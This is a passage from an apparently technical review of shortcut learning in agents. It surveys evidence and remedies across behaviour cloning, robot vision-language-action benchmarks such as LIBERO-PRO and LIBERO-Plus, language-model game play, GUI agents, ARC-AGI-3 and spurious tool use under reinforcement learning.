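Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the diagnosis to reliance on the previous action, which they called the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the agent can work out past actions from what it observes. The agent can easily do this without any number on the screen. For example, if two successive frames show the car in the same place, the driver was probably braking.

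Researchers trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks, showing each one the current observation and the one before it. They also trained a separate small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. A policy that copies its own past actions should be easier to predict than the expert, and the imitator was easier to predict on all six tasks. The network's error was about eight times smaller for the imitator than for the expert on Hopper, and about 38 times smaller on Humanoid. Across the six tasks, the imitators that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the least reward.

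A robot that gets stuck for another reason also produces predictable actions, so this measure can't fully separate cause from effect. Recordings of individual failures give more specific evidence. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended when it needed to bend it. Some copies of the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move, like the car at the light.

### What happens with more data and larger models

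The experiments so far used small networks. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing about 40 3D games, including *DOOM*, *Quake* and *Minecraft*. The full collection has more than 8,300 hours of play at 20 frames a second. The models receive earlier actions as well as images because this made their movements more like a person's, but it also meant they could use copying as a shortcut from the start.

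They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous frame, and three random numbers. Its causality score is

*c* = log *p*(brake | obstacle, light off) − log *p*(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.01 in the second scores log(0.9/0.01) ≈ 4.5. A copying network with the probabilities swapped scores −4.5. Deeper networks reached a good solution faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule would solve the problem.

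Real games have no such list of causes, so for the large models Yue and colleagues measured how much the output depends on the images. They took a recorded sequence and replaced each frame, with probability one half, with a frame from another scene in the same game, leaving the recorded actions unchanged. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities before and after the swap at ten points in the sequence. A pure copycat, which relies only on past actions, would score zero.

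The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, though larger models did not reliably score higher on the smallest dataset, 30 million frames. One plausible reason for the general trend is that copying the previous action fails only when the player switches actions. A large model with plenty of examples can reduce its remaining error by learning what on the screen precedes a switch.

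A higher score doesn't show that the model relies on the right features, because a model that chose its actions from the wallpaper would also react strongly to a swapped frame. The score also depends on how confident the model is. If a swap moves the probability of one of two buttons from 0.6 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.08, but a move from 0.9 to 0.1 gives 1.76, although the preferred button changes in both cases. Yue and colleagues found that the score kept rising even after the models had begun to overfit, and they advise reading it together with the error on unseen recordings.

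Actual play improved less clearly. In a hovercraft race built for testing, the average lap time fell from 41.1 seconds for the smallest model to 36.8 for the largest, but times varied widely between runs. In a simple shooting game, scores hardly differed between models. People who compared videos of the models' play preferred the larger models.

The same project also found a cause of bad play unrelated to copying. The training software and the playing software shrank images with different functions. The results looked identical to a person, but this difference and video compression both contributed to the gap between good scores on recordings and poor play. When an imitator predicts well but plays badly, it makes sense to check for such mismatches before blaming a shortcut.

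### Robot models that repeat a memorised movement

Imitation is also the usual way to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that models are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects shifted so slightly that a person can't see the difference. A model could pass by recognising the scene and repeating the movement that goes with it.

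The variants of the LIBERO benchmark change the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks mostly failed when the positions or the task changed. When objects were moved in one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

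The arms' movements are better evidence than the scores. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still went to its usual place and closed on air. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" left the movement almost unchanged. Unfamiliarity with the scene alone would not explain why the arm went so precisely to the old spot. These are individual demonstrations, though, and don't show how often each error occurs.

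*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for some of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that normally uses a second camera on the robot's wrist.

| Model | Standard | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
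| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| The same without the wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

The largest drops in success are not the best evidence of shortcuts, because moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, and a model trained from one viewpoint has had no chance to learn to correct for that. The effect of extra training supports this explanation. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded movements in altered scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful replays. The model's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose for the arm, which the new recordings did not vary.

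With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one on the group of tasks that involve picking out an object, but much worse on long tasks. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object from the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. For example, when told to fetch the butter, it fetched the alphabet soup named in the training instruction for that scene.

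Fei and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that almost all the models ignore language. A model that ignored its instruction completely would score the same after the instruction was reworded, but the ten models' scores fell by about 25 points on average. The drop also depended on the tasks. In the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 99.0% of reworded object tasks but only 53.2% of reworded tasks in the Goal group, where every task starts from the same scene. The models seem to use the instruction mainly when the picture doesn't already determine the task.

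### How datasets link the scene to the task

Developers often train general-purpose robot models on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes recorded by many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that combining data this way produces shortcuts. The individual datasets vary little and barely overlap, so a scene's appearance indicates which dataset it came from and therefore which tasks are likely. The researchers instructed three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another dataset.

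Their formal argument uses *u* for what should determine the movement, such as the instruction and the object's position, and *v* for what should not, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between the two by

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / [*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)],

where *I* is the information that one factor gives about the other and *H*, the entropy, measures how much a factor varies. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Take two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and suppose that the factors are independent within each. Then

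*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within the two datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, *C* = 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so *C* = 8 and the link falls to about 0.33.

That fall exaggerates the effect of variety. In both cases *I* is exactly 1 bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording belongs to and rules out the other dataset's tasks. Variety only stops the viewpoint from identifying a single task. To remove the link altogether, the datasets have to share tasks or viewpoints. *I* is zero if they contain the same tasks, or the same viewpoints, in the same proportions.

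Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO by filming one set of object positions from one range of viewpoints and a second set from another. They then swapped the pairings for the test, so only the combinations were new. More variety within each half of the training data and smaller differences between the halves generally reduced reliance on the viewpoint. But when they gave every task its own viewpoint, raising the number from two to ten, the success rate of one model, MiniVLA, fell to zero on the swapped pairings. Each viewpoint now identified a task, so the extra variety had made viewpoint a stronger cue.

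A test on a real robot arm gave a similar result. Xing and colleagues trained π0 further on two tasks, one filmed from the left, for example, and the other from the right. When they asked for the second task from the first task's viewpoint, the arm often did the first one instead and succeeded on only 20% of such swaps. When they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the arm stopped doing the wrong task. The experiment is small, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified which cues models take from the full collection.

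### Newer robot models

Some models from 2026 hold up much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% success on standard LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, about 2 points above π0.5. The best of the ten models in the 2025 tests, before any extra training, reached 69.6%. ΔWAM was trained on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, without recordings of altered scenes. It succeeds 96.2% of the time when the arm starts in a different pose, one of the hardest changes for the earlier models. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects still cause trouble. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) also reports gains over its baselines for two models, each in six of the seven kinds of change.

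A high score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't show that a model follows instructions, because the benchmark rewords instructions without changing the task. ΔWAM succeeds on 91.2% of tasks with reworded instructions, but it could still rely heavily on the scene. LIBERO-PRO is a stricter test because it changes the task, and models have improved more slowly on it. Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)*, a public table of results, lists six models from April 2026. The best, PRTS, succeeds on 31.5% of changed tasks and 24.3% of tasks with moved objects. For π0.5, the figures are 0.8% and 20.8%. OpenVLA scores zero on both, but it averages 47.6% over all four kinds of change because it does almost perfectly when only the wording or the look of an object changes.

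## Language models as players

Unlike the robot models, a large language model often plays a game without any training on its levels, but its training text includes rules, strategy guides and discussions of most famous games. The suspected shortcut is therefore a recalled strategy or habit rather than a memorised level. Recall becomes a shortcut only when the model applies a familiar strategy to a game it doesn't suit, or can't use the strategy once the game looks different from usual.

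### Tic-tac-toe and Nim in disguise

A model that depends on remembered boards should play worse when the same game is presented without a board. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this by rewriting tic-tac-toe. In one version, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a magic square, a 3 × 3 grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. Another presents the game as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. Every version has the same game tree, meaning the same possible sequences of moves with the same results.

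Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows the percentage of its moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move is equally good. Brackets show the percentage of its reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Ordinary board | Numbers to 15 | Numbers to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
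| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
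| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

Most scores barely change, which suggests that the models do more than match positions to memorized boards. But Flash Lite's error rate on the river story is almost seven times its rate on the ordinary board, and Qwen's is more than five times its own. A model can also write much more to get the same score. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens (word fragments) per move on the ordinary board and about 3,600 on the river story.

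A model that recognises tic-tac-toe can translate the position back to the ordinary board and use a strategy it remembers. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and a model may also recognise the game without naming it. They point out that Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries when the total was 30, yet it played almost perfectly. The river story supports their view less, because the two models that named the game least often also made the most mistakes. Weaker models may be worse at both recognising and playing. It would help to compare one model's moves when it names the game with its moves when it doesn't.

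The results for Nim were steadier. Players take stones from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever takes the last stone loses. The hardest disguise reverses the action, so players add stones until the piles reach a target size. GPT-OSS 120B still chose optimally 91.7% of the time in that version, compared with 98.0% in ordinary Nim. But Nim has a compact formula for finding good moves, and a model that recalls it can play well from any position. Such recall isn't a shortcut, because the formula works however the game is described.

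A stricter test would change the rules so that the remembered strategy loses. Suppose two piles remain in Nim, one with two stones and one with a single stone. If taking the last stone loses, the only winning move is to take both stones from the larger pile. If taking the last stone wins, the only winning move is to take only one stone from that pile. A model that recalled the wrong version would choose the wrong move.

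In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran a test of this kind with a text game about cooking. When told that the game's cooking rules differed from the usual ones, the strong models followed the stated rules in 90% to 99% of positions. Their habits evidently did not override a rule they had just read, though a rule they had to discover by playing might be harder to follow.

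Familiar positions may also help language models. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS 120B drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against one that sometimes made mistakes. It lost slightly fewer games to the weaker opponent, but 23 games against it ended because the model gave an illegal or unreadable move, compared with 8 against the perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training text.

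### A key with nothing to open

A habit from other games can also mislead a model when nothing about the task is disguised. Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model in the same family, move through grid mazes one square at a time. They showed it the whole grid, including the goal. Some mazes contained a key, and the instructions did not explain what it was for.

| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
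|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally good paths, with a key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

In the maze with a key but no door, three quarters of the model's wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with goals, since keys in games usually have a use. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected useless keys, but they had learned the habit in the game itself.

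The key is an added distractor, so the result doesn't show that the model needs keys to find its way. Adding the key barely affected success when there was no door, and lowered it by only about 4 points in the maze with two paths. Picking up an unexplained key might be a sensible precaution. Replacing the key with a meaningless symbol would show whether the model responds to keys in particular or to any extra object.

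### Editing the last observation

Many agents read a record of what has happened so far, then choose from a list of actions. Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems that do this in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. They edited only the last observation in a record, in two ways. A relevant edit changes which action is correct, while an irrelevant edit, which serves as the control, does not.

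The systems did fairly well on household tasks described in text. The four strong systems discussed most (Clef, Gemma, Qwen and Jev) changed their decision after 71% to 96% of relevant edits and kept it after 89% to 97% of irrelevant ones. They did much worse on customer-service tasks, where editing one field in a customer's record changed the action that company policy required.

| System | Changed its decision after a relevant edit, household tasks | Changed its action after a relevant edit, customer service |
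|---|---|---|
| Eikos-27B | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79% | 57% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 64% | 41% |
| Torchcast-27B | 59% | 40% |
| Clef-27B | 91–96% | 22% |

The systems had usually read the edited field correctly. Clef and Qwen, for example, answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but often chose the same action as before the edit. A test that checks only whether an agent has noticed a change would miss this failure.

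A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the systems' mistakes had causes other than repeating a habitual action. The experiment used new tasks with an ordered list of rules, in which the first rule that applies determines the action. Jev mainly had trouble putting the facts together. It chose correctly every time when it received a short list of relevant and irrelevant facts, but only 79% of the time when the same facts were scattered through a record. Its mistakes included skipping an earlier rule and acting on a true fact that no rule mentioned. Clef had more trouble with irrelevant facts. It was especially prone to the second mistake, and removing the irrelevant facts raised its accuracy by 33 points.

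The systems did use the history. On household tasks that depended on an earlier observation, deleting the history reduced Gemma's accuracy from 92.6% to 22.6%. In a grid world where the current view nearly determines the next move, deleting the history slightly improved Gemma's accuracy.

### Removing the screen or the instruction

Some language-model agents operate phone apps and websites from screenshots. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open agents of this kind. In one experiment, they removed either the screenshot or the instruction from steps that an agent normally got right. If the agent still chose the right action, they counted this as reliance on a shortcut.

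UI-TARS-1.5-7B still correctly declared a task complete in 98.9% of cases when given only the instruction, and in 73.2% when given only the screenshot. When the correct action was to press the back or home button, another agent, GUI-Owl-7B, chose it only about 2% of the time if either input was missing, so it seems to have needed both.

The results without a screenshot are weak evidence of a shortcut because the instructions in these tests described the next step, not just the overall goal. An agent told to go back doesn't need the screen to know which button to press. Success without an instruction is more suspicious, but a screen can also make the next step obvious. Giving the agent an instruction that conflicts with what the screen usually calls for would be more informative than removing the instruction or the screenshot.

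Cheng and colleagues found better evidence by changing the screen. When they blacked out the button that an agent was supposed to press, OS-Genesis-8B still clicked in the right place more than 90% of the time. The agent could have worked out the button's position from the rest of the screen or from the black patch. But when they enlarged the quarter of the screen that contained the button, which moved the button to new coordinates, the agent's success fell by 96 points, and about 96% of its clicks landed near the old position. It had apparently learned where to click on that screen without learning to find the button. This failure was not typical, as most of the other agents rarely clicked near the old position after the enlargement.

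### When only the timing changes

A language model can take many seconds to choose an action, and most games don't wait that long. *GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small real-time games, each with a copy that changes only the timing so that the player doesn't have to react quickly. In one game, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The models played from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard.

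| Model | Real-time games solved | Copies solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

Astra fails in real time mainly because it responds slowly. This is a simpler explanation for its 57-point gap than a reliance on fixed timing like the step-counter's. Aggarwal and Welleck tested it by slowing the original games without changing anything else. Astra solved 17% at a quarter of normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% when the game paused until the model acted.

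Astra also did better when it could write code. It wrote scripts that monitored the screen and clicked without waiting for the model's next response, and its success rate in real time rose to 31%. In a game with moving gears, a script tracked the gears and estimated when to act. These scripts responded to what was on the screen, unlike a memorised list of moves.

Response speed can reverse which model does better. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Someone who saw only the live scores could mistake a slow player for one that doesn't understand the game.

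### The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3

When a game is unfamiliar, a model is less likely to be recalling a strategy for it. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of original puzzle games. According to *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026), a player sees a grid of up to 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a few numbered actions, but has to discover what the actions do, what the rules are and how to win. The 135 games are divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to the notes *gap between human frontier models*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, says players can't memorise the games because some are hidden.

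Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also reviewed the models' play and found that a common failure was falling back on familiar game patterns, which would be a shortcut learned from other games.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, also contributed to the low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with a new harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness.

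Newer models do well on the hidden games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with ARC Prize's standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, again with a special set-up from the provider.

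Solutions memorised from the public games can't explain the 62.7%, because the semi-private games are different. However, a company's model receives the semi-private games while it plays them, so the fully private set is a stricter test. The team that won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with a system that can run offline, which avoids sending the games to an outside company. Measuring how much familiarity with the public games helps would require testing one model on the public and semi-private games with the same harness. Otherwise, the effect of the harness, which was 37 points for Astra, could hide the effect of memorisation or be mistaken for it.

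### How often a cue must accompany a tool

In most of these tests, nobody knows exactly what the model learned from its training text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, avoided this problem by adding their own misleading cue to the training. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is useful. The task isn't a game, but the model has to choose an action, and the experimenters controlled how often the cue accompanied each kind of question.

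One cue was a made-up web source label at the start of every factual question. After training, the researchers added the label to mathematics problems and measured

Δ = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without it).

On simple school problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, a Δ of 39.2 points. The questions were the same in both cases and searching didn't help answer them, so the label caused the extra searches.

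They then varied the reliability of a cue, which was an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The first column gives what percentage of the training questions with this cue were factual.

| Cue accompanies factual questions | Δ on hard mathematics | Δ on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
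| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared below 80%. The exact threshold is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues trained only one model at each level and tested only one cue this way. This result also differs from CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a lot. One possible reason is that an agent loses its reward when it misses the coin, while an unnecessary search doesn't reduce the reward as long as the final answer is right.

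The shortcut was strong only when the cue suggested a tool that the model had learned to use. During training, the model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but it made little progress in mathematics. Labels that suggested Python, when added to the mathematics problems, led to little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. Putting those labels on the factual questions instead raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

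As a remedy, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. A correct answer normally has a reward of 1, so one unnecessary search reduces it to 0.5 and two reduce it to 0. With this penalty, Δ fell to between 0 and 0.3 points for all three search cues, and accuracy did not fall overall.

However, the penalty may not have removed the link between the cue and searching. The model almost stopped searching on mathematics problems, with or without the cue, so it may have learned only that search is never worthwhile there. Testing it on factual questions that it can answer without searching would help settle this. If the cue still made it search more often on those questions, the shortcut would have survived the penalty.

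## Training changes that reduce reliance on shortcuts

The penalty on unnecessary searches changed what the model earned reward for. Researchers have also tried to reduce shortcuts by changing the agent's experience, how the training algorithm weighs that experience, or the image the agent receives. Each change breaks only particular correlations, so an agent can improve on one test variant but not on another.

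### Keeping varied experience in the training data

DQN maintained its performance in the altered mazes with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps but not with one of 10,000, which soon discarded the varied play from early in training. Suau and colleagues suggest that a better rule for choosing which steps to keep might help, but they did not test one.

In the T-Maze and Diversion, continued exploration compensated for the small buffer, and replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones stopped its decline. Neither change helped in Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Figures from *Breaking Habits* show that an agent that reaches the cell next to the door has rarely arrived without the key.

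| How often the agent takes the best action | Visits without the key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% at most |

Adding noise to the agent's actions helps only if it takes the agent to situations where the shortcut fails. This version of the maze has two actions, so half of all random actions are correct by chance. Under 20% noise, an agent that would otherwise always choose correctly still takes the best action 90% of the time. At that rate, at most one visit in a thousand contradicts the rule "if I am here, I have the key". The 2024 version of the maze differs slightly, but the same reasoning should apply.

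Noise also has drawbacks. A robot may not be allowed to act at random near people, and enough noise changes which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes slips while walking beside a cliff should take a longer path away from the edge.

### More levels, and the cues they leave intact

In early work on generated levels, Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels to find how many an agent needs before it plays new levels as well as familiar ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and even those trained on 16,000 did worse on new levels than on familiar ones. In 2020, some of the same researchers repeated the measurement on the 16 games of Procgen and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

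These figures are about memorising levels. The agents that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than either figure. The extra levels did not help because the coin was at the far end of every one.

Let *q* be the share of the generator's levels in which the cue and the goal come apart. The chance that a training set of *N* levels contains no such level is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If a shortcut has probability *q* of failing in each independently generated level, the chance that it works in all *N* training levels is (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is 1%, this is 37% for 100 levels and about 0.004% for 1,000, so adding levels soon produces one where the shortcut fails. If *q* is zero, the shortcut works in every level, however many are added. The generator then has to vary the cue itself, as when researchers moved the coin in a few CoinRun training levels or when SMACv2 randomised the armies'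 starting positions.

Delfosse and colleagues propose doing this widely in JAXtari by randomising the games' rules and appearance during training. They expect no slowdown because the modifications are compiled into the game. They present this kind of training as a use for the software, not as a result. The designer still has to think of the right feature to randomise, and its values must not depend on the correct action. For instance, giving every robot task its own camera position added variety but made the viewpoint a stronger cue.

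### Scoring actions against the average

In policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, each action the agent tries changes the network in proportion to a score for that action. The score can be *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward expected after action *a* in state *s*. Most implementations use the advantage instead, which subtracts the average value *V* of being in that state:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

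Researchers adopted the advantage function because it makes updates less erratic. *Breaking Habits* argues that it also weakens policy confounding, the misleading correlations that an agent's own routine creates.

The derivation starts with a network that has kept only part of the state, such as its location in the maze. Its estimate of *V* is then an average over every combination of situation and action that occurs at that location, weighted by frequency. Let *p* be the frequency of one combination, *Q* its value, and *Q̃* the average value of all the others. Then *V* = *pQ* + (1 − *p*)*Q̃*, and subtracting this from *Q* gives

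*A* = (1 − *p*)(*Q* − *Q̃*).

As a combination becomes routine, *p* approaches 1 and its advantage shrinks towards zero. A rare combination keeps nearly its full weight.

The next table applies this to an agent in Key2Door that moves right into the door from the neighbouring cell. We assume the network has information only about the agent's location.

| Best action taken | *Q* with the key | Advantage with the key | *Q* without the key | Advantage without the key |
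|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With *Q* as the score, every routine success strengthens "move right here" with full weight, while walking into the door without the key scores 0 and so produces no correction. Using the advantage instead eventually makes one such mistake outweigh 150 routine successes.

That comparison overstates how well the remedy works, because an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time rarely makes this mistake. It lacks the key on at most one visit in 1,000, and moves right on only a tenth of those. The two scores also give the same update on average, as the paper acknowledges, so the benefit depends on training with limited batches of experience. The protection may come more from shrinking the updates for routine successes, so that they stop overwriting what the network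 learned earlier, than from magnifying mistakes.

In experiments with ten training seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions of the three mazes, while those trained on *Q* did badly in the altered ones. REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. In this version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. The agents trained on *Q* neglected this input, while those trained on advantages responded to it more.

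PPO normally uses advantages already, but most versions also rescale them in each batch by subtracting the mean advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if nine samples in a batch have an advantage of 0.006 and one has −0.044, the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so rescaling turns 0.006 into about 0.33 and −0.044 into −3. Routine successes then change the network about 55 times as much as they would without rescaling. In the altered Key2Door maze, PPO failed with rescaling and did well without it.

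Larger batches partly rescued the agents trained on *Q* in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

The derivation requires estimates of *Q* to come at least partly from rewards the agent actually received. If they come entirely from a network that ignores the key, they contain the same error and the formula no longer holds. The method can also do little about a cue that the level generator never varies. When every coin is at the end of its level, there are no rare episodes with the coin elsewhere for the advantage to emphasise.

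### Removing the background

A policy can't follow a cue that is missing from its input. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested this by blanking out everything on an Atari screen except the objects. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace each object with a white rectangle, and planes give each type of object its own image layer. They trained PPO agents on the original games, with three seeds per input type, then ran them on altered versions. Each cell in the table gives the score on the original game, then on the altered version.

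| Variant | Screen image | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, fighters recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| *Freeway*, all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| *Amidar*, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
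| *Freeway*, cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| *Pong*, opponent frozen | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
| *River Raid*, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 | – |

When the colours changed, agents given object masks, which keep colour, lost much more performance than agents given binary masks, which remove it. The planes may have failed in *Amidar* because the software put the pigs in a different layer from the enemies they replaced. None of the inputs kept the agents from failing in *Freeway* when the cars stopped.

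The *River Raid* result shows that masking the input to reduce reliance on shortcuts can create a new one. The player flies a jet along a river, which the masks remove as background. Agents with masked input still matched the image-based agent on the standard game, so they had evidently learned the river's course through practice. When the variant straightened the river, they lost about two thirds of their score, while the image-based agent lost 15%.

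In *Pong*, the agents with object masks could still see the opponent's paddle, yet they played almost perfectly when that paddle froze. Blüml and colleagues suggest this is because convolutional networks favour things that are close together on the screen, and the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle.

The evidence that changing the input prevents the shortcut is weak, though. The confidence intervals for binary masks and planes run from about −2 to 20, which suggests that scores varied widely between trained agents. Ordinary image-based C51 agents in the same paper scored 18 against the frozen opponent, whereas the C51 agents in the study of simplified Atari games fell to −13. Whether an agent learns this shortcut seems to depend on details of its training as well as its input, and three seeds per input are too few to separate the two effects.

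The journal version, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the layered input. It reports that agents using this input were substantially more robust to controlled changes and scored competitively on the original games. Agents given both the layers and the ordinary image were also more robust than agents given the image alone. A combined input could keep the river visible, but it would bring back the background cues that the masks removed.

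### Giving positions relative to the player

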